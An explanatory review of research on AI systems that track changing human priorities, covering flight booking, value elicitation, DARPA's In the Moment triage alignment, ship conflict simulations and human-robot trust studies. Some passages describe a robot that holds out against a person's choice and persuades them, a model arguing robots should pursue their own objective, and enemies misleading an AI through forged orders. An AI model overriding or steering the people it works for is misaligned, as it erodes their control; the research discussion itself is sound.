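The avoidant user is the hardest to help. If the traveller answered only half of the system's questions, each question would be worth half as much, and a $10 question would pay only when p was between 0.08 and 0.87. The dependent user seems the easiest to help, but her scheduled changes also come later in the conversation. After her goal changed in a way that affected the answer, Just Ask succeeded only 31% of the time, compared with 56% for the rational user. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings to put agents under different kinds of pressure, so the results can't show how common such users are or how patient real people are.

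### Switches and changes the user can undo

A booking site could avoid some of these questions by giving the traveller a switch for business or leisure. Like an order to a military unit, the switch gives the system the new priority directly, so it can respond immediately without estimating anything. But she has to remember to use it, and if she forgets on one business trip in five, she loses an average of $48 per business trip, almost five times the cost of a question. Booking.com has found that few customers state the purpose of their trip, which suggests that forgetting would be common.

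Inference can cover for a forgotten switch, and a visible switch can correct a wrong inference. The system could set the switch itself, show a notice such as "Showing faster flights for a business trip", and let her change it back with one click. Suppose that reading the notice costs her $2, undoing a wrong setting costs another $10, and she overlooks one notice in four. The cheapest response then depends on p as follows:

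| Probability of business | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Recommend A without a notice |
| 0.01 to 0.12 | Recommend A with a notice |
| 0.12 to 0.82 | Ask |
| 0.82 to 0.98 | Recommend B with a notice |
| Above 0.98 | Recommend B without a notice |

With these numbers, the system does best to adapt and notify the traveler, rather than ask first, when it is fairly sure, and to adapt silently only when it is almost certain. Notifying loses its advantage over asking if the notice arrives after she has paid for a non-refundable ticket. Undoing the change must also restore everything that depended on it, including the hotel and the shuttle.

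If she doesn't undo the change, the system should count that as weaker evidence than an answer. If p starts at 0.85, a truthful "yes" would raise it to 1, but no response to the notice raises it only to 0.96, because a holidaymaker might have missed the notice.

A two-way switch is also too crude for some travellers, such as the freelancer whose working time is worth only $30 an hour. It would be better to ask her whether arriving six hours sooner is worth another $240. Her answer is all the system needs to choose between these two flights.

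### Updating a value model through questions

Krupskis (2023), in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, tested questions of this kind for apps that encourage healthy habits. Such an app might keep advising a user to drink water at a party where she would rather have a soft drink with her friends. Krupskis wanted these apps to update their model of a user's values during use, instead of relying on what she entered at the start.

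The prototype stored a number from −10 to 10 for the effect of each choice on each value, such as the effect of water on health or enjoyment. It first asked about the choice in general, then in a particular setting. The second set of answers supplied adjustments for that setting, which the model added to the general numbers. The other scenarios involved running in the rain, eating out with friends and staying up late before a deadline.

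Some versions asked participants to compare drinks, such as how enjoyable water is compared with soda, while others asked about each drink separately. Comparisons cut the number of questions from 56 to 28, which Krupskis expected to reduce fatigue. Participants then corrected any numbers that didn't match their values, and fewer corrections meant a more accurate model.

The results, from 15 participants aged 19 to 24, were contradictory. In the graphical interface, people made an average of 5.3 corrections after comparative questions and 1.3 after separate ones. In the text interface, the averages were 0.8 and 5.1. Krupskis suspects that differences in procedure affected the results. In the text version with comparisons, participants reviewed the numbers alone, and people left alone tended to say they were satisfied sooner.

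The model was also poorly suited to comparative questions. If someone said that water was much healthier than soda, the model recorded 10 for water and −10 for soda, even if they thought water was neutral and soda was harmful. One participant could not record that rain made running even less safe, because her score was already −10, the minimum. The traveller's booking system needs only the value of her time relative to money, so it avoids the first problem, but a cap on the hourly value could cause the second.

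Participants described their values in different settings, but the study didn't track changes in those values over time. For longer-term changes, such as those after starting university, Krupskis suggests checking in every month or quarter. Someone who flies twice a year would then be asked about her values more often than she booked flights, so it would make more sense to ask when she starts planning a trip.

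## Changing priorities in military missions

When a military unit searches a row of buildings, the mission's commander decides whether speed or safety comes first. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and what the situation should be when it ends. For the search, it might be to get a hostage out alive before a deadline. If the plan fails, the soldiers can change their route or pace as long as they still serve that purpose. The Australian Army gives soldiers this freedom as part of a doctrine called mission command, as West, Keene and colleagues explain in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*.

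A system that works with the unit has to distinguish a change of method from a change of priority. If the soldiers start entering through back windows, they have changed their method, and the system can learn this by watching them. If the commander hears that the hostage is already free and puts safety first, the priority has changed. The soldiers may not know this yet, and they had no authority to make the change themselves.

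Military missions also differ from a flight booking in that several people act at once, communications fail, and an enemy may feed the system misleading evidence. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) lists the first two among the open problems for US Army research. Most methods that learn from human feedback learn from one person or treat several people as one. Methods designed for a hierarchy usually have only two levels and take feedback at one of them, while an army has many levels of command. Methods that allow for poor communications tend to assume simple limits, such as a time delay, but in war a link may work only intermittently.

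### Why a soldier's behaviour is weak evidence

Suppose the unit slows down before the third building. An order to put safety first would explain this, but so would a jammed door, an injured soldier or a wait for the team next door. Let the system start with a 5% probability that safety has replaced speed as the priority since the last building. Assume that the unit slows down in 90% of cases when safety comes first and in 30% when it doesn't. The table applies Bayes' rule to this and to other evidence, starting from 5% each time (all the numbers are invented):

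| Evidence | Probability that safety now comes first |
|---|---|
| The unit slows down | 0.14 |
| Three soldiers slow down, each counted as separate evidence | 0.59 |
| An order arrives, and false orders are rare (1 in 1,000) | 0.98 |
| An order arrives, and false orders are common (1 in 20) | 0.50 |
| No order arrives, and the radio link works | 0.003 |
| No order arrives, and the link is down half the time | 0.03 |

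A system could easily make the mistake in the second row. Three soldiers who move together slow down for the same reason, so the probability should stay near 0.14.

A genuine order is far better evidence than behaviour. The calculation assumes the system receives 95% of genuine orders when the link works. But if an enemy can forge orders, the same message leaves the system with even odds. Silence is also weaker evidence when the link is unreliable, because the commander may have sent an order that never arrived.

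An enemy can mislead the system by provoking behaviour as well as by faking messages. If the enemy knows that the system treats slowing down as a sign of caution, a few harmless packages with wires sticking out could make the unit hesitate and the system switch its priority to safety. Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, warn that an attack on a team's decision-making may do worse than stop it, by leading the team into decisions that work against the team itself.

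Sometimes an unchanged priority requires a change in behaviour. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe a medic whose main priority is saving as many lives as possible. She starts with the casualties who have the best chance of surviving, then turns to the most critical ones once she has saved enough of the others. An observer might conclude that she now cares more about the worst injured, although her values have not changed.

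### Measuring how a medic decides

DARPA's In the Moment programme avoids this problem by measuring people's priorities before the system makes any decisions. DARPA (2022) noted when announcing the programme that two experienced leaders in the same situation may choose differently, and that often neither is wrong. The programme studies whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to a system that shares their priorities. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as this willingness to delegate, and describes the alignment score as a way to establish how much trust is appropriate.

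The first subject was medical triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. DARPA divided the work among separate teams, which it named in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax would build the systems, and CACI would run the evaluation.

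McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for four decision attributes:

| Attribute | How far the medic gives priority to |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | the medic's own safety when triage is dangerous |
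| Search or stay | looking for more casualties over treating the ones already found |

To measure an attribute, researchers give the medic a series of short situations, called probes, that each force a choice. A probe for affiliation focus might describe two soldiers with similar injuries, one of them from the medic's own unit. A single answer reveals little, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They used fewer and filled the gaps with kernel density estimation, which places a small curve over each answer and adds the curves into a smooth profile. This method can't detect a tendency that the probes didn't bring out.

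The profile is a distribution because people aren't perfectly consistent. One medic may favour her own unit slightly in every case, while another favours it strongly in half the cases and shows no preference in the rest. Their averages could be the same, but a system that copied the first would be a poor match for the second.

Answers on a questionnaire may also differ from what someone does under pressure. McVay and colleagues therefore let medics move around and treat patients freely in virtual reality. The attribute scores predicted the order in which medics treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat, but the researchers don't report how large these effects were.

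### Setting a system to a target

Once a medic has a profile, the simplest way to align a system with it is to describe it to a language model. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray et al., 2024) tested this approach on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. The prompt explained the attribute and asked the model to decide as a person with a high or low level of it would.

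They also sampled the model several times to make its decisions more reliable. For a target of high fairness, they collected five answers with the high-fairness prompt and five with the low-fairness prompt, then subtracted each option's low-fairness votes from its high-fairness votes. If patient A gets four high-fairness votes and one low-fairness vote, A scores 4 − 1 = 3. Patient B gets one high-fairness vote and four low-fairness votes and scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the system treats A.

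Alignment accuracy is the share of decisions that match the option labelled for the target. Without a target, Llama 2 13B matched the high options 49.4% of the time and the low ones 50.6%. With the full method, it reached 83.0% for high targets and 86.4% for low ones. Falcon 7B hardly responded, scoring 46.5% and 48.9%. Both models are now very old. The scenario writers also meant the labels to be obvious to people, so the results show that prompts can set a model's priorities in clear cases, but not how well this works in less clear ones.

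In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more severely. The unaligned system treats the thief first, but it treats the other person first when its target is set to high moral desert, meaning that good conduct earns priority.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, take the final choice away from the language model. The model first scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, giving its reasons and using similar past cases as a guide. A formula then picks the option closest to the target:

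distance(x) = √ Σ (s(x, i) − t(i))²

Here s(x, i) is the score of option x on attribute i, t(i) is the target for that attribute, and Σ sums over the attributes. Suppose a medic must choose between a civilian hurt while shielding others and a soldier from her own unit who carelessly caused the explosion. Treating the civilian scores 0.9 on merit and 0.1 on affiliation, while treating the soldier scores 0.2 and 0.9. If her target is 0.9 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation, the distances are 0.1 and 0.99, so the system treats the civilian. If her target changes to 0.3 and 0.9, the distances become 1.0 and 0.1, and it treats the soldier.

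Because the language model doesn't have to score the options again when the target changes, the system can take on new priorities immediately, like a weight-conditioned policy. Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions and chatbot answers. One test used six moral attributes with seven levels each, so the same scores could be used for all 117,649 possible targets. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware describes using the same approach for the programme's triage systems.

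A target gives the level of each attribute that the chosen option should have but, unlike a set of value weights, does not give the attribute's importance. The formula above gives a mismatch on affiliation the same weight as one on merit, even when affiliation hardly matters. Adams and colleagues note that a different formula could weight the attributes by person or context, and Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant.

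The last step is to score how well the system matches the person. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, P for the person and Q for the system:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P × log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q / M)

M is the average of P and Q. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a medic favours her own unit in 80% of cases and the system does so in 60%, the divergence is about 0.03. If the system does so in 20%, it is about 0.28.

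Low divergence doesn't guarantee agreement on individual patients. A medic and a system that each favour their own unit 80% of the time could still disagree in up to 40% of cases if they make their exceptions for different patients.

### What the medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each person's attributes, then chose the available targets that matched the person best and worst. Each participant saw decisions by an aligned system, a misaligned one and a baseline, and rated their trust in each.

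Trust increased with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. Alignment therefore accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings, leaving most of it to other influences, such as how readily a person trusts any decision-maker.

The results for delegation look much stronger. Each one-point rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to 73%. The size of this effect is hard to judge because McVay and colleagues don't explain how large a difference one point represents. Participants who delegated chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time when they had to pick one.

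The 5% and the 85% are compatible. Someone who finds the aligned system slightly better may choose it nearly every time in a direct comparison, even if she rates the two systems similarly and other people's ratings vary widely. But a forced choice between two systems can't show whether she would rather make the decision herself, and this choice was made with no lives at stake.

An earlier pilot found a similar effect in people with no medical training. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, presented 263 civilians with triage decisions that matched or contradicted their own. A match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Explanations helped most when the person already agreed with the system, so they seemed to reinforce trust more than create it.

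In October 2025, British researchers used the programme's methods in a trial at military sites in Colchester and Oxfordshire. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), by the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. Withholding this separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about AI, but it also means the trial can't show how willing participants would be to delegate to a medic they knew was an AI. Dstl announced the trial in March 2026 without giving results.

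### From triage to cybersecurity

DARPA originally planned for the second phase to cover triage after mass-casualty events, but the phase that began in April 2025 moved to cybersecurity instead, according to Kitware. In cybersecurity, a system has to balance keeping data secret (confidentiality), keeping it accurate (integrity) and keeping services running (availability). If an intruder gets into a hospital's network, disconnecting the network protects patients' records but cuts off the doctors who need them, so competent administrators could disagree about when to do it.

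The programme aims for people to prefer the aligned system to a baseline 85% of the time, up from 60%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents these figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much greater change, since someone might prefer the aligned system in every comparison and still delegate nothing. The 85% that McVay and colleagues report comes from military medics and triage, so it doesn't show that the programme has met its goal in cybersecurity. Kitware's January 2026 account describes the cybersecurity phase's methods and goals but gives no results.

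### When priorities change after the target is set

McVay and colleagues call the programme's approach dynamic because a system can take a different target for each person, task or field, in contrast to alignment that is the same for everyone. They don't mean that the system can detect when a target has gone out of date. Cohn and colleagues treat decision attributes as stable traits, because a profile measured in advance would be of little use if they weren't.

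The robot in Bhat and colleagues' reconnaissance study estimated a person's weights during the mission, whereas an In the Moment system doesn't look for new priorities once someone has set its target. Of the four abilities needed to follow changing values, it infers beforehand and can adapt quickly, but it leaves detecting and asking to people. If a commander decides halfway through a triage operation that medics should stop searching and stay with their patients, someone has to enter a new target for "search or stay". The system would then use the distance formula to apply that target to the next decision.

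This has advantages in a war. An enemy can't mislead the system about a shift in priorities if the system doesn't infer such shifts, and a medic can inspect the target before relying on it. But the programme's trials didn't examine whether anyone would have time to update the target under fire, or who should be allowed to.

The target also describes a person, but the mission's priorities come from the chain of command. A medic who scores high on searching may be ordered to stay. The system should follow that order while it is in force and leave her profile unchanged, as with the employee in Tzeng and Dignum's example.

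### Changing a system between missions

West and colleagues think it is unrealistic for current technology to adapt during contact with an enemy. They propose adapting it between engagements, when people have time to examine what happened and test a change. In their example, a route-clearing robot is told to put speed ahead of stealth because the threat has changed. This changes the value weights, and if the robot accepts such settings, an operator could adjust them before the next mission without retraining the robot.

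Most of their proposal concerns slower changes. They want the army to be able to produce, check and install a software update within 24 to 72 hours. Their three cases are of this kind. US Marines fooled a surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, Russian forces in Ukraine adopted camouflage that confused drones, and jamming disabled the radio links of robotic vehicles during a NATO exercise. In Ukraine, soldiers and volunteers retrained the recognition model, and a fix reached the drones within days. None of the three cases involved a change in the mission's purpose, so they are better evidence that armies can quickly update a system's knowledge than that they can update its priorities.

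Authority is a large part of the problem. Mission command allows soldiers to improvise, but doesn't authorise them to alter their equipment's software. West and colleagues found no process in Australian doctrine for changing a system's autonomy settings or mission parameters in the field. They also worry that if soldiers make these changes informally, two units could end up with incompatible systems. They propose agreeing limits in advance, testing changes in a simulation and giving a specialist unit the power to make them.

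Lane and Rexwinkle, at the US Army Research Laboratory, want ordinary soldiers to be able to retrain a system in the field, using little data and no outside experts. They call this soldier-guided adaptation. The aims include better movement, target finding and decision support. Their 2023 presentation sets out these requirements but doesn't report any results.

Retraining a system from soldiers' examples can teach it the wrong lessons. If a tired unit demonstrates how to clear a street, the system may learn the effects of the unit's fatigue along with its skill. It could also mistake a local habit for the commander's intent. Because these lessons are spread across the numbers in a neural network, nobody could read and correct them as they could an explicit setting for speed.

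### When orders, rules and goals conflict

Even a system with the right priorities may be unable to satisfy all of them. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) examines this problem using simulations of an uncrewed ship.

In the first scenario, a ship has urgent orders to return to port. Twenty nautical miles from port, it receives a report that a sailor fell overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles, but the sailor may be up to 15 miles back. One approach weighs the value of a rescue against the value of reaching port, as a reward function would. Across 1,000 simulated cases, this produced a sensible balance overall, but in some, the ship found the sailor, calculated that it was running short of fuel and left.

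Most people would consider abandoning a sailor in sight far worse than failing to find him. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a different rule, which lets the ship give up the search when fuel runs low but requires it to complete the rescue once it has found the sailor. This did almost as well on both objectives. A system that represents priorities only as fixed weights on outcomes has trouble with this case, because the importance of the rescue depends on whether the ship has already found the sailor. A designer could add an objective to avoid abandoning a sailor in sight, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

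In the second simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the responding ship can reach only one in time. Ranking duties doesn't help because all four attacks involve the same duty. Going to the nearest ship, or to the one with the highest likely ransom, did worse than considering both the likely ransom and the chance of arriving in time.

Command then sends a memo reporting that more merchant ships now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. A system that ignores the memo wastes effort on ships that don't need help. The facts have changed while the system's priorities remain correct, but from outside this can look like a value shift. Jones and colleagues add that the same claim in a random social media post should carry less weight. A system that changes its plans in response to information has to track the source of that information.

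Sometimes a system can resolve a conflict between duties by finding another option. In one scenario, an unidentified object is drifting in the shipping lane during a pirate attack. The ship can fulfil both duties with a plan that no weighting of them would have produced: it sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and comes back later.

From these cases, Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge that a system needs, including what type of conflict it faces, how reliable its information is and which facts would help resolve the conflict. None of the earlier methods they reviewed covers all seven. They didn't ask people what the ship should do, so the claim that its behaviour would match human expectations rests on their own judgement. Few readers will disagree with that judgement in the sailor's case. The pirate case is more doubtful because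 it measures success by ransom avoided, and a crew might object to a measure that values them less than a tanker.

### Human judgement over weapons

In these simulations, the ship makes its own decisions. For weapons, the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve every strike, since a commander could exercise judgment earlier, for instance by deciding where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

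In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University read the directive as requiring human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force, but complain that it doesn't explain how to achieve this. They think a final human veto comes too late, because by then the software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow choice.

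A system that infers mission priorities may act on a trade-off that its operator never evaluated. For example, an operator might approve a search plan on the understanding that the system will put civilian safety first, and the system might later infer from the unit's behaviour that speed matters more. A rule that only a person may change priorities would prevent this, but it would delay the change whenever communications fail.

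Annett and Giordano propose building command authority into the software in advance, as constraints and adjustable weights. They sort a system's behaviour by how often it changes. Commander's intent and policy change slowly, while reactions to local conditions change fast. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each kind of behaviour according to the mission's priorities and the acceptable risk. Commanders would control the system mainly by choosing these settings, and would be responsible for them as well as for individual decisions.

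The article is an opinion piece and reports no tests. It doesn't explain the hardest step, turning a sentence of commander's intent into a weighting function, or who could revise the function once an operation has begun. The sorting by speed also fits the building search poorly. If the hostage turns out to be free, the mission's purpose can change from one door to the next, even though the surroundings and the enemy stay the same.

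## Effects of adaptation on trust and teamwork

A system that shares a person's priorities may earn more of her trust, as it did with In the Moment's medics, but the two won't necessarily work better together. Bhat and colleagues measured trust and performance in their simulated reconnaissance mission, where the system could adopt a person's priorities as she used it.

### A search with an adviser

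The participant guides a soldier through 40 sites in 25 minutes, looking for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and an advisory system recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, and meeting a gunman without it reduces health by 5 points. Since 23 of the sites contain gunmen, a participant who never used the robot would lose 115 points, while one who always used it would spend about ten minutes deploying it. The participant makes the final decision, then uses a slider to rate her trust in the system.

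The adviser gives health a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives time the rest, 1 − w. Bhat and colleagues first ran the mission with simulated people, and set the basic cost of both an injury and a deployment at 10. If p is the probability of a gunman, and the adviser ignores how its advice will affect later trust, it should recommend protection when

w × p > 1 − w

An adviser with a health weight of 0.9 recommends protection once p passes 0.11, while one with a weight of 0.6 does so only once p passes 0.67. With these losses, an adviser with a weight of 0.5 never recommends protection, even though that weight sounds neutral.

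Bhat and colleagues compared three versions. The non-learner assumed the participant shared its weights. The non-adaptive learner estimated her weights from her choices and used them to predict whether she would take its advice, but still based the advice on its own weights. The adaptive learner used her estimated weights for both the prediction and the advice.

To estimate the weights, both learners combined the noisy-choice model with trust:

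P(she follows the advice) = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is her trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that she would have chosen the recommended action on her own. The more she trusts the adviser, the less we can learn about her values from her agreement. Suppose that, on their own, a cautious person would choose protection 90% of the time and a hurried one 30%. If trust is 0.2 and the adviser recommends protection, the cautious person accepts 92% of the time and the hurried one 44%, so acceptance is fairly good evidence of caution. If trust is 0.9, the figures are 99% and 93%, and acceptance is almost no evidence.

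### Higher trust without a clear gain in performance

In the experiment with real people, 24 students each completed three missions, one with each version, without knowing which was which. The learners started with no information about the students' values. These are the averages:

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
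| Sites where the student followed the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser, on a seven-point scale | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Learning a student's weights made almost no difference unless the system also adopted them. Adopting them raised trust and reduced workload, and the students felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Even so, their intention to rely on the adaptive learner stayed just below the midpoint of the scale.

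Their belief that they had performed better has less support. Bhat and colleagues calculated performance as

w × (percentage of health left) + (1 − w) × (percentage of time left)

using the weight that each student had stated before the mission. The three averages did not differ significantly. Scores varied a great deal between students, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so the experiment could have missed a real improvement of a few points.

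Bhat and colleagues think the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices whatever the adviser recommended. If so, the students agreed with the adaptive learner largely because it recommended what they would have done anyway. Bhat and colleagues suspect that this agreement raised trust and lowered workload, so the students may have been responding partly to being agreed with, and not only to the quality of the advice. A useful comparison would have been an adviser that guessed each student's next choice and recommended it.

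### When misaligned priorities damage trust

In the simulation, misalignment damaged trust mainly when gunmen were common. The simulated people judged advice in hindsight, counting it as a success if the other action would not have turned out better by their own weights. Someone with a health weight above 0.5 would want protection only if there had been a gunman. An adviser with a weight of 0.5 always recommends going in without protection, so its advice to that person fails wherever there is a gunman. Gunmen were present at about 30% of sites in the low-risk simulation and 70% in the high-risk one. The adaptive learner kept trust high in both.

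Alignment alone did not always produce high trust. When the adviser and the simulated person were both extremely cautious and gunmen were rare, trust was low because most of the protection turned out to be unnecessary. Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching someone's values completely may not always be best and suggest looking for a middle ground.

These results follow from the rule that the simulated people used to judge advice. Real people may be more forgiving of a precaution that proves unnecessary. The experiment with students doesn't show whether they are, because it used only a high-risk mission.

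Neither study shows whether adaptation can keep up with a value shift, because the learners assumed one fixed weight per mission. A student whose soldier has 20 points of health left may care more about the next injury than she did at the start. High trust could also hide such a shift. If her priorities changed so that she would choose the recommended action only 30% of the time on her own, she would reject the advice at about one site in 14 with a trust of 0.9. With a trust of 0.4, she would reject it at about two in five, which would give the adviser much more to learn from. Poor advice would eventually reduce her trust and make rejections more common, but until then, higher trust would delay detection of the shift.

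The task was also simple, with two objectives and two actions. Bhat and colleagues point out that having more actions makes it harder to judge whether a recommendation was good.

### Starting with a good estimate

The advantage of adapting disappeared when the adviser started with a good idea of what people wanted. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports the experiment with the 24 students and another with 30. For the second group, the adviser started with the average weights from earlier data on similar students doing the same task, which leaned towards protecting health.

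Average trust was 0.73 for the non-learner, 0.71 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.72 for the adaptive learner, and the students followed the advice at 35 or 36 sites with each of them. Performance was 61.5, 60.3 and 55.8. None of these differences was significant. The only significant difference was that the students intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34). Bhat and Shi suggest that even its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. This explanation is a guess, and the result could be due to chance. If there were no real differences and the seven measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30%.

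Users trusted the non-learner with a good starting estimate more (0.73) than the adaptive learner that started without one (0.65). The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that much of the benefit in the first experiment came from correcting a poor starting point. Similarly, if nearly all of a booking site's customers were holidaymakers, the site could assume $15 an hour for everyone and gain little by learning. Bhat and Shi expect personal adaptation to matter more when users are less alike than a group of students. It should also matter more when priorities change partway through, because even a good starting estimate can become wrong, but neither experiment tested this.

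### Working with a system whose priorities move

People can work around a system's faults if those faults stay the same. Hunt and colleagues treat predictability as one of three components of trust, alongside capability and integrity. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* argues that teams of people and AI won't outperform either working alone unless the people can understand and predict what the AI will do. This is an expert committee's judgement rather than an experimental result.

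Research on software updates shows how an improvement can make a team worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust an AI's recommendations for elderly patients. Suppose that the AI is wrong about 20 patients in every 100, all of them young, and that she checks the young patients and catches every error. An update halves the errors to ten, but five of them now concern elderly patients, whom she no longer checks. The AI has become more accurate, yet five errors get through where none did before. (The numbers are invented.)

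The paper's remedy is to train the new version with a penalty for breaking users' established expectations, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the training to individual users and improved the trade-off between accuracy and meeting expectations by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. Both papers deal with new versions of a model, not changes in value weights. But new weights can break a user's expectations in the same way, and an adaptive system may change its weights from one site to the next.

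A system that makes predictable errors may cost the traveller less than one that is right more often but errs unpredictably. Suppose six of her ten trips are holidays, and checking and correcting a booking takes $10 worth of effort. If the system always books flight A, she has to correct only the four business trips, which costs $40. An adaptive system that chooses correctly nine times in ten would cost her $186 in wrong flights if she never checked, or $100 in effort if she always did. Unchecked, it would have to be right about 98% of the time to cost less than the fixed system. But this assumes she always remembers to correct the business trips. If she forgets one in five, the fixed system costs her $224, and the adaptive system is cheaper even if she never checks it.

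A system could reduce the need for checking by announcing when its priorities change. The National Academies cite NASA work that calls for two-way communication about a mission's goals and the reasons for them, but they report no test of whether announcements make changing priorities easier to work with. Bhat and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this either, because the students didn't know which version they were using. Announcements also take time to read. The National Academies propose comparing how long an AI takes to resolve uncertainty with how long the team has to act, and a team at a door with a hostage behind it may have only seconds. Changing priorities only between engagements, as West and colleagues propose, would give people time to adjust, but the system's priorities could be out of date until then.

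Another way to keep a system predictable is to let it adapt only within fixed limits. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner et al., 2023) takes this approach to self-driving cars. A neural network learns how fast a person drives, how closely they follow other cars and when they change lanes. It passes these preferences to conventional controllers, which carry them out while enforcing safety rules such as a minimum following distance. The driving style can therefore vary from person to person, while passengers can still rely on the car not to tailgate.

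### When both sides adapt

People adapt to systems as well, and two parties that keep adjusting to each other may fail to settle. In the example from *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot are moving a table, and one wants to turn it clockwise while the other wants to turn it anticlockwise. After a disagreement, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α, which the paper calls her adaptability. Suppose that the robot also switches to her direction, with probability r. They agree on the next attempt only if exactly one of them gives way:

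P(agreement) = α × (1 − r) + (1 − α) × r

If a person and a robot both always give way, they keep swapping directions and never agree. With a person whose adaptability is 0.75, a robot that always gives way needs four further attempts on average to reach agreement, while one that never gives way needs 1.3. By this calculation, a robot that always gives way does worst with the most accommodating people.

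A third team member can make the problem worse. Suppose one soldier slows down because of a cut hand. The system infers that safety now comes first and advises her partner to slow down too. When he does, the system counts his behaviour as confirmation and becomes more confident in the new priority, although neither soldier has changed priorities. Its advice may also persuade the first soldier that there is danger ahead. To avoid this, the system has to discount behaviour that its own advice may have caused.

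According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), once people change their behaviour in response to a robot, the robot's best policy is to pursue its own objective, allowing for how they will respond, instead of maximising their reward function. This helps the team only if the robot's objective is better than theirs.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested three versions of a robot arm. In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to steer the arm and clear two bottles from a table. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then designated the other as the better choice. One version of the robot always went for the better bottle, and another always followed the participant. The mutually adaptive version was a compromise. It estimated how willing the participant was to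 change their mind, and it held out for the better bottle if they seemed flexible and gave way if they insisted. Its calculations assigned 11 points to the better bottle and 10 to the other, and subtracted up to 0.32 points for each step of disagreement. Holding out for more than about three steps could therefore outweigh the better bottle's one-point advantage.

By the last of three attempts, nine of the 16 people working with the mutually adaptive robot had switched to the bottle it favoured, compared with two of the 17 whose robot always followed them. The mutually adaptive robot achieved better results than the one that always followed. People trusted it more than the robot that never gave way, and not significantly less than the one that always followed, though the groups may have been too small to detect a modest loss of trust.

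This is good evidence that a robot can sometimes resist a person's choice without losing her trust. It is weaker evidence that resistance helps, since the favoured bottle was better only because the researchers said so. The participants yielded to the robot's persistence, and a robot with a mistaken objective might have persuaded them just as easily. Nikolaidis and colleagues had also warned them that the robot had "a mind of its own", which may have made its resistance easier to accept.

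### When team members disagree

Adapting to a team as a whole assumes that its members want the same thing. Suppose two soldiers have health weights of 0.9 and 0.6. Under the costs in Bhat and colleagues' simulation, the first wants protection whenever the chance of a gunman exceeds 11%, and the second only when it exceeds 67%. They disagree about every building where the chance is between those two figures. An adviser that averages their weights will recommend protection when the chance exceeds 33%, which the second soldier will often find too cautious and the first will sometimes find reckless. If the adviser adapts to each soldier separately, it may tell one to go in and the other to wait for the armoured robot.

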